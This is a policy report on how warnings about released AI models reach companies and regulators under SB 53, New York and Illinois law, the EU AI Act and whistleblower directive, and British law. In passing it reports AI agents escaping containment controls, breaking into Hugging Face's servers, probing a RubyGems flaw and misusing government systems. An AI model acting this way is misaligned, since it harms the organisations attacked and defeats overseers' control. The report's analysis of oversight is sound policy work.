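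The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrated on models rather than staff. The company planned to keep updating its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) after deployment. It would also "aim" to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed a material, unmitigated risk to the public. This goes further than the three state laws, none of which generally requires a company to share such information before harm occurs, but the word "aim" leaves the decision to the company. Google's general code of conduct prohibits retaliation against staff who report misconduct, but that may not protect staff who honestly disagree about a test result.

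A policy against retaliation does little to settle disputes over why a company dismissed someone. OpenAI had such a policy when it dismissed three safety researchers, and people dispute whether their conduct or their concerns led to the decision.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to four voluntary steps: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). A committee of each company's board would evaluate internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

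The accord could help with warnings about released models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes the companies' promise of controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. An outside auditor who checked those controls might ask what had happened to earlier warnings, and could report the answer to directors without going through the managers involved. But the steps described in these reports include no channel for employees and no promise to restrict a model if an auditor finds a problem.

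President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

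### Repairing a hosted model

A company that decides to act on a warning about a hosted model has several options, from adjusting a filter to withdrawing the model.

Stronger filters are usually the quickest and least disruptive remedy, but they also block honest users. Suppose a model handles a million conversations about biology each week, ten of them with people who intend harm. The existing filter stops six of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 conversations. A stricter filter stops nine but wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. Switching to it would stop three more dangerous conversations a week and wrongly block about 9,000 more, many of them with students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model would have helped the people in those three conversations, so choosing a remedy reopens the dispute about biological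 uplift.

Filters also tend to fix only the problem someone demonstrated. If the evaluator reports one way of rewording a request, engineers may block it and miss similar ones. She, or someone with her skills, needs to test the repaired model before anyone treats the matter as closed.

Banning an account affects far fewer people, but determined users can return, as the people behind the chikungunya platform did.

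A company can instead restrict the most sensitive help to people whose identity and workplace it has checked. This would stop many anonymous novices, but it would be less effective against trained scientists working for a hostile government, who may have genuine laboratories and respectable job titles. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases might have passed the check. It could also shut out independent researchers and small laboratories that can't easily prove who they are.

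Withdrawing a model stops all new use of it. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a company can do this almost immediately, but also that every customer loses the model because of a concern about a few. Dangerous users can switch to a rival's model if it gives the same help, so the developer may also need to warn its competitors.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down fully, but SB 53 left this out, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Both proposals concern the ability to shut a model down, but for a hosted model, deciding to do so is harder than the shutdown itself.

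### When the weights are already public

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Its developer can take the file off download sites and ask cloud companies to stop running it for their customers, but these steps do little more than reduce casual use. A warning may do more good if it leads the developer to keep the next model's weights private or to remove hazardous biology from its training data.

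Once a model has been released, the defence has to move to later points in an attack. A DNA supplier that knows what the model can do could adjust its screening, as suppliers did after the Microsoft researchers' private warning. But screening cannot catch orders sent to suppliers that don't screen. Laboratories can also control access to dangerous samples, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks, but these measures protect people only if they work quickly enough.

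The person who most needs the warning may therefore work at a DNA supplier rather than at the AI company. SB 53 would not protect a covered employee who told the supplier, because suppliers are not on its list of recipients. The employee could instead tell the Attorney General or a federal authority and hope they passed the details on.

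## Can American authorities act on a warning, and must they?

American authorities can often act on an insider's warning about a released model, but no law clearly requires any of them to assess it. Several can demand a company's documents, but forcing a company to restrict a model is harder and usually takes a court order or a federal order on national security grounds. California is now testing how much a court will do through a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

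| Authority | Must it assess an insider's warning? | Does it have the expertise? | Can it demand documents? | Can it make a company restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | No | In law, less clearly in AI or biology | Yes | Only through a court |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, it must review only companies' own incident reports | Still building it | No clear power | No clear power |
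| New York's Attorney General and new AI office | No clear duty | The office is very new | The Attorney General can | Only through a court |
| Illinois's Attorney General and emergency agency | No clear duty | Untested | The Attorney General can | Only through a court |
| Federal AI testing centre | No | Yes, but it has few staff | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | In consumer protection | Yes | Through a settlement or a court |
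| Commerce Department | No | Partly, through the testing centre | Yes, when enforcing export controls | Yes, for foreign users |
| FBI and police | No | The FBI has weapons specialists | Yes, in a criminal investigation | Not directly |
| Congress | No | Limited | Yes, by committee subpoena | Only by passing a law |

### California's Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. SB 53 requires it to review critical safety incident reports from developers. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents, but it may choose whether to review those reports.

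The biology evaluator could use the public form, but her finding is not a critical safety incident, and the office could lawfully leave her report unread. An official who read it and agreed with her could do little more than pass it on. SB 53 gives the office no power to fine a developer, demand its test records or restrict a model, so LawAI is right that the office lacks clear powers to compel change. California's governor can commandeer private property in a declared emergency, but he would first have to decide that an unproven danger from a chatbot was an emergency.

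The office may still get better at judging what it receives. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and 11 others, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. California is still deciding some basics, including how much detail to expect in safety frameworks and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. The report concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

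Government also has to compete with AI companies for the people who could do the checking. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

### California's Attorney General

The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, also runs a whistleblower hotline. LawAI notes that the law directs him to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This is the closest California comes to a duty to follow up. Referral works well when a caller reports unpaid wages, because a labour agency investigates them. When a caller reports a dangerous model that breaks no rule, it is unclear which authority is appropriate. The Office of Emergency Services can't compel anything, and LawAI found that no federal authority had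 established jurisdiction over such risks.

LawAI also found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate where no law is broken. That is still true of his duties, but his powers are wider than SB 53 alone suggests. California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so a practice can violate it without breaching any rule written for AI. Public nuisance law covers conditions that harm or obstruct a whole community. A serious enough danger could itself violate either law.

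### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta used these two laws, and not SB 53, as the basis for the case he brought in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. It arose from the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Events moved fairly quickly by the standards of litigation:

- **July:** About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face days later, and it told the public on July 21.
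- **August 26:** OpenAI acknowledged in a report that experimental models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.
- **September:** Bonta opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on September 30, the day OpenAI said that it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.
- **November 16:** Bonta sued, just under four months after OpenAI's first announcement.

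California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively but still tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI, so insiders' public statements are already part of a state's case, though no insider's report is known to have started it.

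OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them at most. The figures may not be comparable, since OpenAI might have told investigators about minor episodes that it would leave out of a public report. Either way, the state got information by asking that OpenAI had not published.

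Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. A company may have fair reasons to redact such material, which could expose weaknesses in other organisations' computers. But if a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it, and customers keep using the product while this happens.

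OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. He also said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas. No court has yet decided who is right.

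California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000. If it counted misleading messages to the public, the total could be far larger. In an earlier case under California's consumer laws, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted the company's individual communications.

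All of this concerns models that OpenAI was testing, and Bonta's complaint treats the released models as safer. Bonta acknowledges that OpenAI tries to reduce the risks by building safeguards into models that the public can use, but objects that the company omits or removes those safeguards during experiments.

### Could the same laws reach a released model?

Bonta appears to think his authority continues after a model's launch. When he announced the September subpoena, he said developers must make sure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether in testing or "once models are placed into service" (quoted in Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

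Other states are already suing over a released product. Florida was the first, filing a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's Attorney General also accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. If that claim reaches trial, a court may have to examine what employees told their managers about a model in use and what the managers did next.

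By November at least eight states were suing, alleging that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Unlike these states, a state acting on the biology evaluator's warning could not point to alleged victims.

Deception is probably the easiest claim to bring in a case about biological uplift. If the evaluator's test records contradicted a public promise about the model's filters, California's Attorney General would need to show that the promise was likely to mislead people, but not estimate the chance of an attack or find a victim. But a judge who found only that the promise was false might order the company to stop making it, and the company could comply without changing the model.

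A claim that the company acted unfairly would concern the model itself. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, and under one of them they weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under that test, both sides would have to argue about biological uplift and the model's value to honest users.

Public nuisance law offers the most far-reaching remedy, since a court can order a defendant to remove the danger. California courts held three companies responsible for lead paint already in people's homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was toxic, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer's marketing. An AI developer could also argue that nobody has been hurt yet, since courts are reluctant to stop a future nuisance unless harm is quite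 likely. It could add that any attack would be someone else's crime, and that the attacker had probably broken the developer's rules by using the model that way.

A state could answer the second argument with proof that managers knew the filters were failing and kept selling access. That proof would most likely come from an insider, so a written warning has some legal value even when the company rejects it.

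Private groups are trying to use the same law. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other organisations prepared a suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders over escapes and attacks by the companies' agents. The case partly answers OpenAI's objection that it was singled out. It also shows that the law can be used without waiting for an Attorney General, although private plaintiffs, unlike the state, must show that they lost money or property. An advocacy group would struggle to show such a loss from a biological danger that had harmed nobody.

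### The Midas Project's complaints

SB 53 has been tested by a complaint about a released model, though the complaint came from outside the company. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted deceptively or against its users' wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them, violating the framework and therefore SB 53.

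OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has not announced any penalty over the release.

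Prosecutors often stay silent about investigations for good reasons, such as fairness to a company that may have done nothing wrong. But someone who has sent in a warning cannot tell from silence whether a team is working on it or nobody has opened it.

The group complained again in September, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control. An employee could tell the Attorney General whether such assessments exist inside the company and contain bad news, which an outside group can't see.

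### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois will divide the work in much the same way from January 2027, with one office receiving companies' incident reports and the Attorney General going to court. Neither state's AI law expressly allows an official to withdraw a model simply because it is dangerous.

Both Attorneys General also have general consumer-protection powers. They can investigate deceptive conduct, demand documents and ask a court to stop the conduct, so a company that made a false claim about biological safeguards could face legal action in either state. The authorities' expertise is harder to judge. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in 2026. It benefits from being in the Department of Financial Services, whose staff are used to supervising large, secretive companies, but their experience with bank accounts does little to prepare them to assess a virology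 test.

### The federal testing centre

The federal body best equipped to understand a technical warning should be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff test new models, largely by agreement with the companies. The centre cannot demand a company's records or restrict its products, and it is not required to investigate an insider's report.

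It is also poorly equipped to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials have recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. This could help an urgent warning reach someone senior, but it could also make an insider wonder whether politics would affect the assessment, particularly if the company was in or out of favour.

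The federal testing scheme would not necessarily cover the evaluator's finding anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the voluntary framework the White House completed in August 2026 concerns models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so an insider could not check what companies had agreed to do.

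### Orders from Washington

The Commerce Department can get a released model restricted within hours, as it did in June when its order on foreign access led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. But export controls are poorly suited to biological dangers because they depend on who is using the model and where. They would not ordinarily stop an American customer from asking for the same help that a foreign user is denied. They also generally exempt published software, so they are of little use once people can download the weights.

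President Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. In October, after Anthropic's models misused government systems, the group announced that companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix them. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) calls this an industry-wide mandate. It is the closest thing to a federal duty to report, but it followed incidents in which models broke into or misused computer systems, so a company could argue that a worrying test result about biology isn't an incident. A presidential task force also can't create legal penalties merely by announcing a rule.

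The administration has also been inconsistent. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration presented its executive order and the White House accord in September. Two weeks later, a federal agency sent subpoenas to two of those companies.

### The Federal Trade Commission

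The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's source. The FTC also planned to compel top executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An evaluator who received a demand would be legally obliged to answer, and a confidentiality agreement would be a weak excuse for refusing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the investigation began in the summer, before most of the year's public resignations.

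The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive claims, and its orders have occasionally covered the technology involved. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built with customers' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, and both cases involved harm to identifiable customers.

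To call the release of a chatbot unfair, the FTC would have to show that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that the model's benefits did not outweigh. But a biological weapon would mostly hurt people who had never used the chatbot. The agency's lawyers and technologists can judge a misleading advertisement, but they would need outside help to assess a disputed virology result. The FTC is also free to ignore a complaint.

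### Law enforcement and Congress

The FBI knows more about biological weapons than most other authorities and has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. It is the right place to go if the insider has seen a particular user trying to make a weapon, because agents can then obtain search warrants, seize materials and arrest people. Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help certain others to do so, but a developer that releases a chatbot for general use has not knowingly done either, even if the chatbot could help some unknown person make a weapon.

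Even when procedures require authorities to follow up on a specific tip, staff may fail to do so. In January 2018, a caller told the FBI's tip line about a young man who murdered 17 people six weeks later at a school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff had never passed the information to its Miami office, although its procedures required them to.

Congress can't order a company to change a model without passing a law, and it has no duty to examine the warnings insiders send it. Individual members have to rely on persuasion. Representative Casar and his colleagues could ask OpenAI about its employees' warnings, but as members of the minority they could not force it to answer.

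A congressional committee can act on a warning by subpoenaing documents and witnesses, and it can hear hazardous details in closed session. It can also make outside evaluators' knowledge public, as when METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, according to Johnson. If a committee subpoenaed the biology evaluator, she would no longer have to decide for herself whether her contract allowed her to speak, but someone on the committee would first have to know that she had something to report.

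## Do the European Union and the United Kingdom give clearer channels and duties?

European Union law protects more kinds of insider than American law. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to make a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. However, the strict duty to follow up an insider's report falls on national authorities rather than the Commission, which supervises the models. British law protects workers who warn of a danger even when nobody has broken a rule, but no British authority has clear power to correct a released model.

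### Who can report a breach of EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. It protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who have left the organisation or who learned of the breach while applying for a job. The protection against retaliation extends to colleagues who help with a report, relatives who might suffer for it, and firms that the reporting person owns or works for.

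This wide coverage is particularly useful to outside evaluators. If a developer cancelled a testing company's contract because one of the testers had reported the developer, both the tester and the company could have a claim, but neither would have one under SB 53.

The Directive is stricter than SB 53's rule for covered employees in one respect, because the report must concern a breach of EU law. But "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and a person may report a reasonable suspicion about a breach that is very likely to happen. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may go to an authority without telling their employer first.

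She may also go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action by their deadline, or if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The Directive's examples of such danger include a risk of irreversible damage, which would fit a pandemic well. She would still need reasonable grounds to think that each thing she published was necessary to reveal the breach, and that would be hard to argue for the exact prompts that get a model to give dangerous help.

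An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement or a private arbitration clause to take these rights away. If it dismisses a worker, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had good grounds. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision.

### The duty to follow up

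The Directive defines follow-up as action to assess whether a report is accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give it to an impartial person, who must follow it up diligently. Within three months, they must tell the person who made the report what they have done or plan to do. SB 53 requires more frequent updates, every month, but sets no standard for the investigation.

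National authorities have similar duties. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six if they can justify the delay. They must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation. None of the American authorities that might hear from the biology evaluator has an equivalent duty.

An authority must look into a report but doesn't have to agree with it. Member states may let authorities close clearly minor cases after assessing them, and each state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports.

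The larger problem is that these deadlines apply only to national authorities, because the Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies, but it sets no deadline for those bodies. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. A national authority that received the evaluator's report would have to acknowledge it within a week. But it could do little about the model except alert the AI Office, which has no deadline for responding.

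The AI Office isn't entirely free to ignore an insider's warning. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time, and EU citizens and residents can complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration. But the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to investigate a model.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

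Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and took effect on August 2, 2026. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful model has inadequate cybersecurity. According to the site, she is protected from retaliation only if EU law governs her working relationship.

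The AI Office opened its own channel at the end of November 2025, and its intended users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). For the first eight months they had no specific legal protection against retaliation, a gap that the Commission acknowledged, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

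The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a channel through which a user can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. She can then follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox, still anonymously. This helps with technical warnings, because an official would need to ask which version of the model she had tested and which filters were on. On the page, the Commission promises confidentiality but gives no deadline for a reply.

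Members of the public can use a separate complaint tool. Companies that build products on another firm's model also have a channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Such a company might notice that a model's safeguards had failed, but it would know less than an insider about whether the developer was already aware of the failure.

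### What the developer must do

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A Claude model trained with too little computing to count as a frontier model in California could therefore still face the European rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold if it is similarly capable.

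Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among these systemic risks. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run "until its retirement", so they continue after launch.

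The breach requirement is therefore much less of an obstacle than under California's general whistleblower law. If the evaluator's managers learned that the model's filters no longer worked and did nothing, they would arguably be failing to reduce a systemic risk, which is a breach. If they had studied her result carefully and rejected it, a breach would be harder to show. But for protection she needs only reasonable grounds to suspect one.

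The duty to report serious incidents helps her less. The AI Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, so what she found would not count until it had led to harm.

Companies also disagree with outsiders about which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no report on an earlier episode in which its agents used RubyGems, a public software repository. Outside researchers revealed that episode and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' account. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is unclear on how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch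 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Soares notes that signatories promise new safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. They also promise to update the safety report they gave the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasoning. If the evaluator's managers accepted her finding, this promise would probably require them to tell the AI Office before anyone was hurt. The three American state laws generally don't require that.

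### From a warning to an order

Once a warning reaches the AI Office, the Act provides a series of increasingly forceful steps.

| Step | When it is available | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | None announced |
| Request for information | The Commission needs facts to check that a developer is complying | Yes, since August 2026 |
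| Evaluation of the model | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Demand for safeguards | An evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | None announced |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned statement that a model poses a particular risk. An alert doesn't have to allege a breach, so it could suit a finding like the evaluator's, but she has no right to make the panel issue one. She would also be safer writing to the AI Office than to a panel member, because the Directive protects reports to EU bodies and an individual member might not count as one.

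Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts until its full powers began. The panel first met only shortly before those powers began, so it can have done little to fill the gap. It has since become more active, holding a special meeting on October 9, 2026 about developers losing control of models and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

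In an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. These experts could repeat the evaluator's experiment without relying on the company's account. No American authority has an equivalent power specific to AI models.

The Commission formally "requests" that a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million, while the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

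The Act says that the Commission "may" take each of these steps, but does not require it to take any of them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. A cooperative company might fix a filter faster this way than under a formal order.

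### The first months of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but general-purpose models come under different articles. While the EU's institutions were still negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded that the delay would not directly affect the powers to request information, evaluate models and demand changes. Those powers began on schedule on August 2.

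The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, including extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. This monitoring bears directly on what companies learn after release.

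The Commission then sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. Both had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

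Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research, and the Act also exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Neither exemption would cover the evaluator's employer if its model was already on sale in the EU, so her warning would give the Commission a firmer legal basis than the cases it has pursued so far.

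In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A withdrawal might achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and is using another. If the new model gives the same dangerous help, officials have to start again.

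The AI Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. A report by the research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others complained that the most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Insiders' reports could make up for some of this shortage, but only if staff have time to read them.

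### Where the European rules stop

Most people who build the leading American models work in the United States. The AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco can give the AI Office useful evidence. But if she has a Californian contract, the Directive generally won't stop her employer from dismissing her for doing so. SB 53 won't protect her for that report either, because foreign regulators are not on its list of recipients. If she warns both California's Attorney General and the AI Office, her employer could claim it dismissed her for contacting the AI Office.

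Even within the EU, protection depends on national law. A country's whistleblower statute might list the EU laws it covers and not yet include the AI Act. Courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can, which would help a worker in such a country, but she might have to persuade a court that she is protected after losing her job. The Directive also does not change member states' rules on classified information, so it offers little protection to someone who tests models on a secret government project.

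The duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-weight models too. The Commission could order a developer to stop offering a model's weights, and hosting sites would probably stop too, but downloaded copies would remain in use. The Act would not usually apply to someone who used a little computing to retrain such a copy and remove its safeguards. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

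The general-purpose rules mostly do not cover biological design tools, even dangerous ones. Under the same guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. ESM3 exceeds the computing threshold, at about 10^24 operations, but it was built to generate proteins. An employee who found that such a tool could design a dangerous molecule might therefore have no breach of these rules to report. She would have a stronger case if the developer had built the tool into a general chatbot.

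### British whistleblower law

The United Kingdom has left the EU and never adopted the Directive. Its own law is older and protects warnings about some dangers even when no rule has been broken. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects a worker who reasonably believes that the information she discloses shows a threat to someone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The danger may arise in another country, and the law sets no minimum number of victims.

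The worker can be wrong, since the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a mistaken belief can still be reasonable. But she has to give facts. "This model is unsafe" would probably be too vague, while a test showing which safeguard failed would be specific enough.

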